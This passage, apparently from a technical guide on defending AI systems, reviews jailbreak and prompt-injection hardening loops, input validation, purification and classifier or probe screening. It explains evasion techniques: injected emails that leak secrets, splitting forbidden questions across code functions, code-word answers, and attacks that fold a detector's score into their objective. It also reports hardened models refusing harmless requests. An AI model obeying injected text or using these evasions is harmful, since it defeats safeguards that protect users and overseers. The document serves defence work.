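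Small differences in these results mean little, and even some large ones are doubtful. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 40% of the time against Zephyr trained with R2D2 and 10% against Zephyr trained with CAT. *MixAT* reports the opposite ranking for the released versions of the same two models, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Both papers used 40 requests from the same benchmark. A team choosing between methods should therefore run the attacks on its own model.

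### Google DeepMind's loop for Gemini

The methods above train models to resist jailbreaks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described a loop for hardening an agent against indirect prompt injection, and both train on real attack text.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, test Gemini as an assistant that can read the user's email and calendar. The conversation contains an invented secret, such as a passport number. The attacker controls one email or calendar entry and succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that passes the secret on. The loop has five steps:

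1. The team creates a large set of realistic conversations with different tools and secrets.
2. Attack programs search for injected text that works on the current model, and a language model turns the successes into many thousands of variants.
3. The team adds a warning to the prompt and runs the model again to obtain a safe response to each attack. A classifier removes responses that still follow the attacker.
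4. The team fine-tunes the next model on the attacks and safe responses. It also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no prepared responses.
5. The attack programs search again, this time against the new model.

The training data included attacks through the email function but none through the calendar function, so the calendar attacks tested whether the defence carried over to a tool not covered in training. The table gives attack success rates for Gemini 2.0, which did not have this adversarial training, and Gemini 2.5, which did. Each figure is for the most successful attack text the program found.

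| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Attacker model guided by a critic model | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Attacker model exploring a tree of attempts | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 resisted random-looking text very well but remained vulnerable to fluent text, especially through the calendar.

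Before running the fifth step, Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on the old model, but succeeded only 18% of the time on the new one. The team acknowledges that it would have overestimated the improvement if it had stopped there and skipped the fifth step.

The attack programs run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that manual searching is too slow when models change so quickly. The fine-tuning goes into the next model version. Shi and colleagues do not state how long a full cycle takes.

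Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ability, and point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard, level with other top models. But there is no matching score for a Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data, so the data's effect on ability cannot be isolated. The attack results have the same limitation, since the two Gemini versions differ in many other ways. They also found that a more capable model can be easier to attack, because it follows instructions better, including the attacker's. They do not expect training alone to solve the problem.

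Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a later version of the loop for products such as Gmail and Docs. It starts with a new attack, which may come from Google's own testers, automated attacks, outside researchers or public reports. Google catalogues the attack, generates variants, and uses them to retrain classifiers, revise instructions and harden Gemini. Simple rules, such as blocking a pattern of text, take effect sooner than an updated model. Gavish gives no cycle length or success rates, and does not regard prompt injection as a problem that Google can solve permanently.

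### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. The attacker writes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can then revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI expects this attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning.

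In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

The loop starts when the attacker finds a new class of successful attack. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it and uses the records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. In December 2025, one such discovery led OpenAI to release a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI did not publish success rates or the time from discovery to release. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

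OpenAI published a larger version of the method in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and a group of defending models at the same time. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unprotected files and earns a reward if its injection works. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so a defender that refuses everything does badly. The attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks when it trained against only one defender, but learned to look for each model's weaknesses when it trained against several.

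OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training its GPT-5.6 model. The results vary widely between tests:

- On attacks and tasks that the team had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts.
- In a rerun of a public injection contest, with GPT-Red attacking each model afresh, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
- A trick that imitates the model's own reasoning had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), it now works less than 10% of the time.
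- GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

The last figure is the least informative about new attackers, because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the same source. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

OpenAI's work also gives the best indication of cycle length. Over about six months, OpenAI used successively stronger attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.2 (its post puts the start at GPT-5.3). If each version number was one release, each cycle lasted roughly five to six weeks. Few companies could copy the method, because training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

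### What hardening costs a release

A team with its own copy of an open model could run the training overnight. The mixed method took four hours on two A100 cards for Zephyr and just over five hours on two H200 cards for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Testing may take longer, and both research papers used only 40 harmful requests because of the computation it requires.

Refusals are the most visible drawback for users. Qwen2.5-32B answered 247 of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest before hardening and 118 after mixed training. Most of these requests superficially resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. However, the hardened model also refused 4 of 40 simple questions, all of which the original had answered.

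Part of the problem is the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that most of the harmful examples were phrased as commands, and that models had learned to react to this phrasing. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests when the user worded them politely. More varied phrasing in the training data, including harmless commands, should reduce both errors.

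Training against prompt injection has the advantage of teaching the model to carry on with the user's task despite the attack, whereas training against jailbreaks teaches it to refuse. This may help explain why OpenAI, which says it tested for excessive refusals, found normal abilities unaffected, although its post gives no scores.

A release test can easily miss a loss of ability. Mixed training lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 81.1% to 80.7%, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 85.4 to 70.3. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that testers usually run multiple-choice exams without the chat template, the markers that a chat product adds around each message. A hardened model may behave quite differently when those markers are present. The test should use the same format as the product and include harmless requests that need a written answer.

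A team can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training if it trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. Multiplying the adapter by a number below 1 weakens the hardening. On Zephyr, *MixAT* found that values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 caused many more refusals. Trying another value takes no further training, but the team has to repeat the attack and usefulness tests.

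When the base model changes, most of this work must be redone. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, and the best settings differ between models. Published recipes can also be hard to reproduce. When *MixAT* retrained Llama 3 8B with the public code for another method, at least one attack succeeded for 67.5% of requests, compared with 40% for the version the method's inventors released. The team can reuse the conversations and harmless test requests but needs to search for new attacks.

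### Teams that use a model through an API

Many teams use a model through a provider's API and cannot change its weights. They depend on the provider to harden the model, but they can still change the prompt and the software around it.

The warning that Shi and colleagues used to produce safe responses also works as a defence by itself. It is an instruction not to reveal the user's private information, placed after any retrieved email or calendar entry. In the calendar test, it reduced the success rate of the strongest search method from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, even though the attack program could adapt to it. On the hardened Gemini 2.5, the rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Position seems to matter a great deal, since a description of injection attacks with examples, placed before the retrieved text, helped only slightly.

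A team can add such a warning without training the model and release it like any other prompt change. The warning may also stop the assistant from sharing information that the user wants shared, such as passport details needed by a travel agent. Shi and colleagues think the warning probably works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one function call, than it would against more complicated attacks.

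Ready-made defensive prompts against jailbreaks have done less well. *MixAT* tested two published ones on Llama 3 8B. At least one attack succeeded on 90% of requests with no defence, 72.5% with one prompt and 100% with the other.

Limits on what the agent can do don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The application can ask the user to confirm before the agent sends an email or makes a purchase, and OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task does not require. These controls remain in place when the provider replaces the model, but the warning needs retesting because its effect depends on how the new model follows instructions.

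## Validating the inputs of conventional models

An input check can reject an input, clean it or raise an alarm. These checks add computation to every request, so it makes sense to run the ones that need the least computation first and skip the rest once an input fails.

### Format, range and request checks

The cheapest checks compare an input, or the request that carries it, with fixed rules.

| Check | What it computes | What it catches | What it misses |
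|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and type | Whether every field is present and has the right type, and whether an uploaded file matches its stated format | Faulty client software, text in a number field, a program renamed as a picture | Any well-formed attack |
| Range | Whether each value lies within fixed limits | Impossible values, wrong units, oversized images | Changes within the limits |
| Cross-field consistency | Whether fields agree, such as a file's stated and actual length | Forged records in which the attacker changed one field and forgot another | Changes that keep the record coherent |
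| Source | Whether the request comes from a known account or device | Anonymous and forged requests | Attackers with real or stolen accounts |
| Rate limit | How many requests an account has sent recently | Attacks that need many queries | Attacks built on the attacker's own model, or spread over many accounts |

The first three checks take far less than a millisecond for a typical table row. A rate limit needs a counter that all the servers share, so it usually adds a short network round trip.

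These rules do little against a small adversarial change, as the toy malware detector shows. The attack avoided an alarm by moving a file's features from (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). All three are still numbers between 0 and 1. The file still runs and the server measured the features itself, so they also agree with each other. Tighter limits would not help, because plenty of harmless files have values like these.

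Rate limits matter most where an attacker has to make repeated attempts. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) contrast a login page, which can block someone after about ten attempts, with spam and phishing filters, where the attacker can retry indefinitely.

A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones, because black-box attacks send long series of nearly identical inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, still got past its detector, but only by adding so much noise that, in the paper's view, the result was useless to the attacker.

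### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is compared with ordinary data. Suppose the toy detector's features are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A simple score is the distance from the average, counted in standard deviations. To raise false alarms on only 1% of ordinary files, the team would set the threshold at 3.4. The original malicious file scores 1.1 and the altered one 1.6, so neither triggers an alarm. The score would catch a broken sensor, an unfamiliar type of file or a crude attack.

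Many published detectors instead use numbers from the classifier's internal layers, where an attack may leave clearer traces. A detector of this kind depends on the classifier's current weights, so a team that retrains the classifier weekly will probably have to refit the detector each time. *GraphRectify* (2026) proposes a way to transfer a detector from one network to another, which could reduce that work.

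### Why published detectors failed

An attacker who knows the anomaly score s can include it in the attack. Instead of maximising only the classifier's loss L, the attacker chooses δ to maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ·s(x + δ)

where λ sets how much weight to give to staying undetected. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may work well against fixed attacks and fail once its own score is part of the objective.

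In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods, many of which failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Other kinds of defence did little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference only made gradients hard to compute, and that a later team broke all thirteen defences it examined.

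Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims. Suppose a classifier and detector together are robust at distance ε: they accept a clean input and label it correctly, and for anything within ε of it they either give the right label or raise an alarm. They can then form a classifier that never needs to reject anything:

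1. Take an attacked input that lies within ε/2 of the clean original.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of the attacked input for a point that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original is in that region.
3. Return the label of that point. It lies within ε of the original, so the label must be right.

The search would take far too long to run, but the argument can still be used to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

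Defenders reply that a detector can be useful even if attackers can beat it, because it makes them do more work. An attacker who has to experiment also leaves a trail of rejected requests. If rejections jump from 1% to 3% overnight, either someone is probing the model or the data has changed, and the team needs to know in both cases. The extra work protects less when an attacker can reuse one successful attack, as with a malicious file sent to thousands of people.

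Some defences have also survived adaptive attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against printed patterns that hide objects from a camera. PAD withstood the attacks, but SAC was easy to bypass. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to a complex model that makes gradients hard to optimise. Earlier defences that relied on difficult gradients were eventually broken, so a better attack might still break PAD.

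### Re-encoding and rounding

An input transformation changes every input slightly in the hope of destroying the attack. Examples are re-saving an image as a JPEG or rounding numbers to fewer digits.

Suppose the server rounds the toy detector's features to the nearest 0.25. The original and altered files both become (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), which gives a 51% probability of malware, so the detector now flags both. An attacker who knows about the rounding only needs to lower the first feature from 0.5 to 0.37, which rounds to 0.25 and reduces the probability to 39%. Rounding raises the change this attacker needs from about 0.07 to 0.13 per feature. But for a malicious file at (0.38, 0.35, 0.3), which is close to two rounding boundaries, rounding lowers the required change from about 0.05 to 0.03.

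JPEG compression also fails against attackers who know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an AI agent that reads a picture of a shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker could visibly alter one product photo, changing each pixel by up to 64/255. With JPEG at quality 60, the agent chose correctly on 40% of attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the compression, and on 8.3% when the attacker did.

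The attacker runs the real compression in the forward pass but computes gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works because JPEG and simple blurring filters change an image very little.

Estimates of how much JPEG compression reduces accuracy on clean images vary widely. Lin and colleagues measured a loss of 3 points at quality 60. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, report that an ImageNet classifier got 45% of clean images right with JPEG at quality 50 and 85% with their own small learned filters. A team should measure the loss on its own model, ideally after training it on images compressed in the same way. Re-encoding a web-sized image typically takes a few milliseconds. Re-encoding executable files is often impossible, since rewriting a program may break it.

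### Purification with a generative model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. Weili Nie and colleagues used one as a defence, DiffPure, in 2022. The server first mixes the input x with random noise η:

x_t = √α·x + √(1 − α)·η

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. A smaller α means more noise, which hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. With too much noise, the diffusion model may reconstruct an object of a different class.

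This check takes much longer than the others because it runs the diffusion model at least once per step. The table combines measurements from *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), which used one H100 graphics card and photographs 256 pixels wide, with those of Lin and colleagues, who used H100s and shop pages of 960 × 540 pixels.

| Purifier | Input | Seconds per purified copy |
|---|---|---|
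| DiffPure (2022) | Photograph | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim (2023), one run | Photograph | 15.88 |
| Lee and Kim (2023), eight runs | Photograph | 46.98 |
| NADD | Photograph | 1.08 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | Shop page | 45.57 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | Shop page | 1.05 |
| DiffCAP | Shop page | 0.57 |

*DBLP* (2025) claims 0.2 seconds per image for its own method. A service with a million requests a day would need 12.5 H100s running continuously at NADD's speed, and 544 at the slowest speed in the table. Some defences also combine several purified copies. Lin and colleagues used four copies per shop page for Divide-and-Conquer, so even the four-step version needs about 4.2 seconds of computation per page.

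DiffPure's measured robustness has fallen as testing improved. Its inventors reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later testers measured about 46.84% using exact gradients averaged over the random noise. Kassis and colleagues then fixed errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. They also purified each attacked image ten times and counted the defence as beaten if any copy fooled the classifier, and by that measure robust accuracy was 17.19%.

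The repeated test matters because the noise is random. If an altered image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. Taking a majority vote over ten purified copies raised robust accuracy to 39.45%, but the server must purify every input ten times. Kassis and colleagues also devised an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by how visible they are instead of by ε. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting.

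Purification fails because the diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and steer its output. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn that newer purifiers, which optimise the image directly, can also look much more robust than they are if the test omits part of the gradient.

Lin and colleagues found more encouraging results on their shop pages. Four-step Divide-and-Conquer kept 87.5% accuracy against attackers who did not know about it and 57.5% against those who did. A version with more noise kept 80.8% against informed attackers but lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points instead of 3. These figures are upper bounds from 60 pages, so a stronger attack could lower them. Purifying photographs also lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in them, by 4 points at full size and by 35.7 points when the photographs were first shrunk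 to 256 × 256 pixels.

Purification makes attacks take much more computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a weak diffusion defence with nine steps took two A100 cards two days. Of the 64 images that were classified correctly at the start, 9 were still classified correctly afterwards. The attack took an average of about an hour and a half per image on one card. That would deter an attacker who needs thousands of images, but attacking a single image remains practical.

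### Setting a threshold from false alarms

A team can set a detector's threshold by deciding what share of ordinary inputs it is willing to reject by mistake. For example, it can score 10,000 recent ordinary inputs that it did not use to build the detector. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. The team should repeat this after every retraining, since both the data and the detector may have changed.

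A false-alarm rate of 1% can still be far too high. With a million requests a day, it produces about 10,000 false alarms. If 100 attacks arrive and the detector catches 60, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. A team that can review only 200 alarms a day needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%. Setting the detector's threshold for that rate would take far more than 10,000 legitimate inputs, because only about two in 10,000 would lie above it.

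Five independent checks that each reject 1% of ordinary inputs will together reject 4.9% of them. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies jailbreak detectors for language models, uses a 5% false-positive rate for comparison with earlier work and treats 1% as closer to real use. It also examines whether thresholds set on curated data hold on realistic traffic. A team can test this by logging its detector's decisions on live requests before allowing it to reject any.

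### One contract for training and serving

If the training code and the server each have their own copy of the validation rules, the copies will eventually differ. For example, the training data may give payments in euros while the server receives cents. It is better to keep the rules in a single versioned file, often called a data contract, that lists each field with its type, unit, limits and relation to other fields. Both programs load the same contract and the same code for rounding or re-encoding. The model registry records the contract version used to train each model, and the server does not load a model if its own version differs.

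A person should approve any change to the limits. If the pipeline recalculated them from each week's data, an attacker could widen them by sending slightly more extreme values every week. A changed contract can also reject legitimate requests, so it should be released gradually, like a new model.

### What happens to a rejected input

The server can refuse an input that fails a check, pass it to a simpler model or send it to a person. Refusal suits format errors, which the sender can usually correct. For suspected attacks, the reply should not include the anomaly score or the name of the failed check, because an attacker could use either to improve the next attempt.

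If a simpler model handles rejected inputs, the service keeps running, but an attacker might trigger a rejection on purpose to reach that model. The fallback should therefore be at least as hard to fool as the main model, or the system should rely less on its answers. For example, a payment system might let the fallback approve small payments but ask for extra confirmation above a limit.

Human review suits rare, high-stakes decisions, but its capacity is limited. If a team can review 200 cases a day, an attacker who sends 1,000 strange inputs fills the queue for five days. Limiting the number of cases per account helps, as does a safe default while a case waits, such as quarantining a suspicious file.

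The team also has to decide what happens when a check crashes or takes too long. Letting inputs through keeps the service available but gives attackers a reason to overload the check. This is a risk with a purifier that needs a second or more per image. Blocking inputs means that a fault in the check causes an outage for all users. A malware scanner for company email can probably hold messages for a few minutes, while a photo-tagging service would lose little by skipping the check and logging that it did.

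## Screening the prompts and outputs of language models

Range checks are of little use when the input is free text, so developers of language-model products often use a second model to screen the text instead. This model can check the user's prompt, the documents the application retrieves, or the main model's answer. Unlike fine-tuning, screening does not change the main model's weights, and a team can usually update the screening model without releasing a new main model.

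### What a screen reads

A prompt classifier scores how likely an input is to be an attack. It can be very small. Meta's first Prompt Guard, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of a small chat model. It looks for both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections.

An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can catch an attack that looked harmless in the prompt. But chat products usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. The product must therefore either classify an unfinished answer or make the user wait.

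An activation probe reads the main model's internal state. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activations, w and b are the learned weights, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the function the toy malware detector used. The main model has already computed h, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a large model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

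A team can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations, which rules out most models behind an API. Like the detectors that read a classifier's internal layers, a probe may become less accurate when fine-tuning or compression changes the main model's weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) calls this problem staleness and studies it in two open models.

### How long the user waits

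Running a prompt check in parallel with the model, instead of before it, cuts the response time from t_model + t_check to max(t_model, t_check). If the model needs 300 milliseconds to produce its first word and the check needs 20, the user waits 320 milliseconds in series and 300 in parallel. The parallel arrangement wastes the model's computation on any request the check blocks, and an agent must still wait for the check's result before it sends an email or runs code.

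Even a fairly large classifier can run a check in about 20 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for its production screen, with nine out of ten calls finishing within 57 to 61 milliseconds. The screen outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and reuses its computation for the instructions that every call shares. These times exclude network delay, and the screen accepts at most 4,096 tokens.

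A screening model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is much slower. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that each token of reasoning needs another pass through the model. With 200 tokens of reasoning, a verdict takes 201 sequential passes instead of one.

For streamed answers, the delay depends on how often the check runs and whether the model waits for it. The table assumes an answer of 20 sentences, each with 25 tokens, at 20 milliseconds per token. One check takes 40 milliseconds.

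| When the check runs | First words appear | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.02 s | 10.00 s |
| Once, after the whole answer | 10.04 s | 10.04 s |
| After each sentence, while the model waits | 0.54 s | 10.80 s |
| After each sentence, while the model writes the next | 0.54 s | 10.04 s |

The last arrangement delays the first words by half a second, but the finished answer by only 0.04 seconds. It works as long as each check takes less time than the model takes to write a sentence. Otherwise, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains, text appears only as fast as it can be checked. If each check took 0.6 seconds, the whole answer would take 12.5 seconds.

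Screens that check every token don't have to wait for a sentence to end, but their overheads vary widely. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured a 12.4% increase in the time taken for a 1,024-token answer, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) claims an overhead of less than 0.5% for its probes, which the company has adapted to 29 open models.

### Meta's open screens

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source screens that Meta also uses in production. One of them, Prompt Guard 2, comes in two sizes. Meta tested both on a private collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts that differed from the training data. The times are for 512 tokens on an A100 graphics card.

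| Classifier | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms (English) | AUC (English) | AUC (other languages) | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.980 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

AUC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. The first Prompt Guard has a slightly higher AUC in English than the larger of its successors, although it catches only a fifth of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. AUC covers every threshold, including many that would block too many users for any product. For a team comparing screens, a better measure is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the team can tolerate.

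Part of Prompt Guard 2's improvement comes from narrowing its task to detecting explicit tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Meta found that trying to detect subtler injections caused too many false alarms, because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted.

LlamaFirewall screens for those injections with AlignmentCheck, an experimental tool that uses a large language model to compare an agent's next action with the user's request. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two screens on AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks, by replaying recorded runs of ten language models.

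| Screen | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

If the two screens made independent mistakes, about 1.2% of attacks would get past both. In the test 1.8% did, which suggests that the screens tend to miss the same attacks. All the attacks used one injection technique, and the runs were recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the screens.

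AlignmentCheck is also slow. Two sample calls in the paper took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, and every action needs a check. At that speed, a task with ten actions would take about 12 seconds longer. Meta recommends full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions, and is considering running them only when the risk is high.

### Judging an unfinished answer

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier to judge an answer after each sentence while the main model continues writing. The training data included many answers cut off near the sentence where harmful content first appeared. The table shows their results on WildGuardTest, one of five benchmarks. A false alarm means the screen flagged a safe answer at any point.

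| Screen | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with instructions only | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard Stream | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 4.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe ones. Its lead over Llama Guard 4 was smaller on some benchmarks than on others. On XSTest, where the lead was smaller, SentGuard caught 92.3% within two sentences and Llama Guard 4 caught 83.3%, with similar false-alarm rates. The SentGuard team created one of the five benchmarks.

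A classifier that judges complete answers well may do badly on partial ones. On the team's benchmark, WildGuard's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 95.4% on complete answers. When it checked the answers sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45.2% of the safe answers. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, which is also true when a server runs several input checks on one request.

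### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The probes read a middle layer of the model and classify only the prompt.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A basic linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by a million tokens of harmless code. Using only the highest-scoring tokens finds the request, but in a million harmless tokens a few will probably score highly by chance. The team chose a probe that averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average.

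| Screen | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

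The chosen probe misses about as many short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It does much worse when another model has rewritten the attack as a story. Both sometimes mistake harmless questions about security for attacks. The probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones, and Flash flagged 14.1%. Developers of a product for security professionals would have to expect more false alarms than ordinary prompts suggest.

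The team trained the probe only on short prompts. Training a similar probe on long prompts gave slightly better results overall but cost 22 times as much. The extra cost matters if every new model needs a new probe.

### What a two-stage cascade costs

A cascade runs an inexpensive screen on all traffic and passes only suspicious requests to a more accurate one. Let c₁ be the cost per request of the first stage, c₂ that of the second, and q the share of requests passed on. Every request pays c₁ and a share q also pays c₂, so the expected cost is

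c₁ + q·c₂

If the first stage needs 0.1% of the main model's compute, the second needs 25%, and the first passes 5% of traffic to the second, the cascade uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35% of the main model's compute. Running the second stage on all traffic would use 25%. The saving shrinks as more traffic reaches the second stage, which attackers and ordinary changes in traffic can cause. If that share rose to 20%, the cascade would use 5.1%, so the second stage needs spare capacity.

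CodeShield, the part of LlamaFirewall that looks for insecure code, runs a first scan that takes about 60 milliseconds and, when needed, a second that takes about 300. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that about 10% of inputs need the second scan, so the same formula gives an average delay of about 90 milliseconds. Few users experience that average, because most wait less than 70 milliseconds and the rest wait over 300.

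A cascade that blocks only what both stages flag will miss any attack that gets past either one. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, since its false alarms use compute and add some delay but don't block requests on their own.

Kramár and colleagues instead rely on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and send the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best setting had a lower measured error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. They put its cost at about one-fiftieth of running Flash on everything. The paper gives the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts were the same length, the cost would be about a twelfth or a thirty-third of running Flash on everything, so the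 claimed saving holds only if the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system, published in January 2026, combines a probe with a cascade. It protects Claude against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) announced an earlier version, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

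Testers found two ways around that system. They split a forbidden question across several code functions and had the model put it back together. They also had the model answer in code words, such as calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless on its own.

To fix this, Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of it, and passed only about 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier uses 1 unit of compute, this cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Any large further saving had to come from the first stage, so they replaced it with a linear probe.

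The production system works as follows:

1. At each token, the probe computes a score from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so a single odd token has little effect.
3. If the average exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
4. The system combines the two scores: z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier. This combined score decides whether to refuse.

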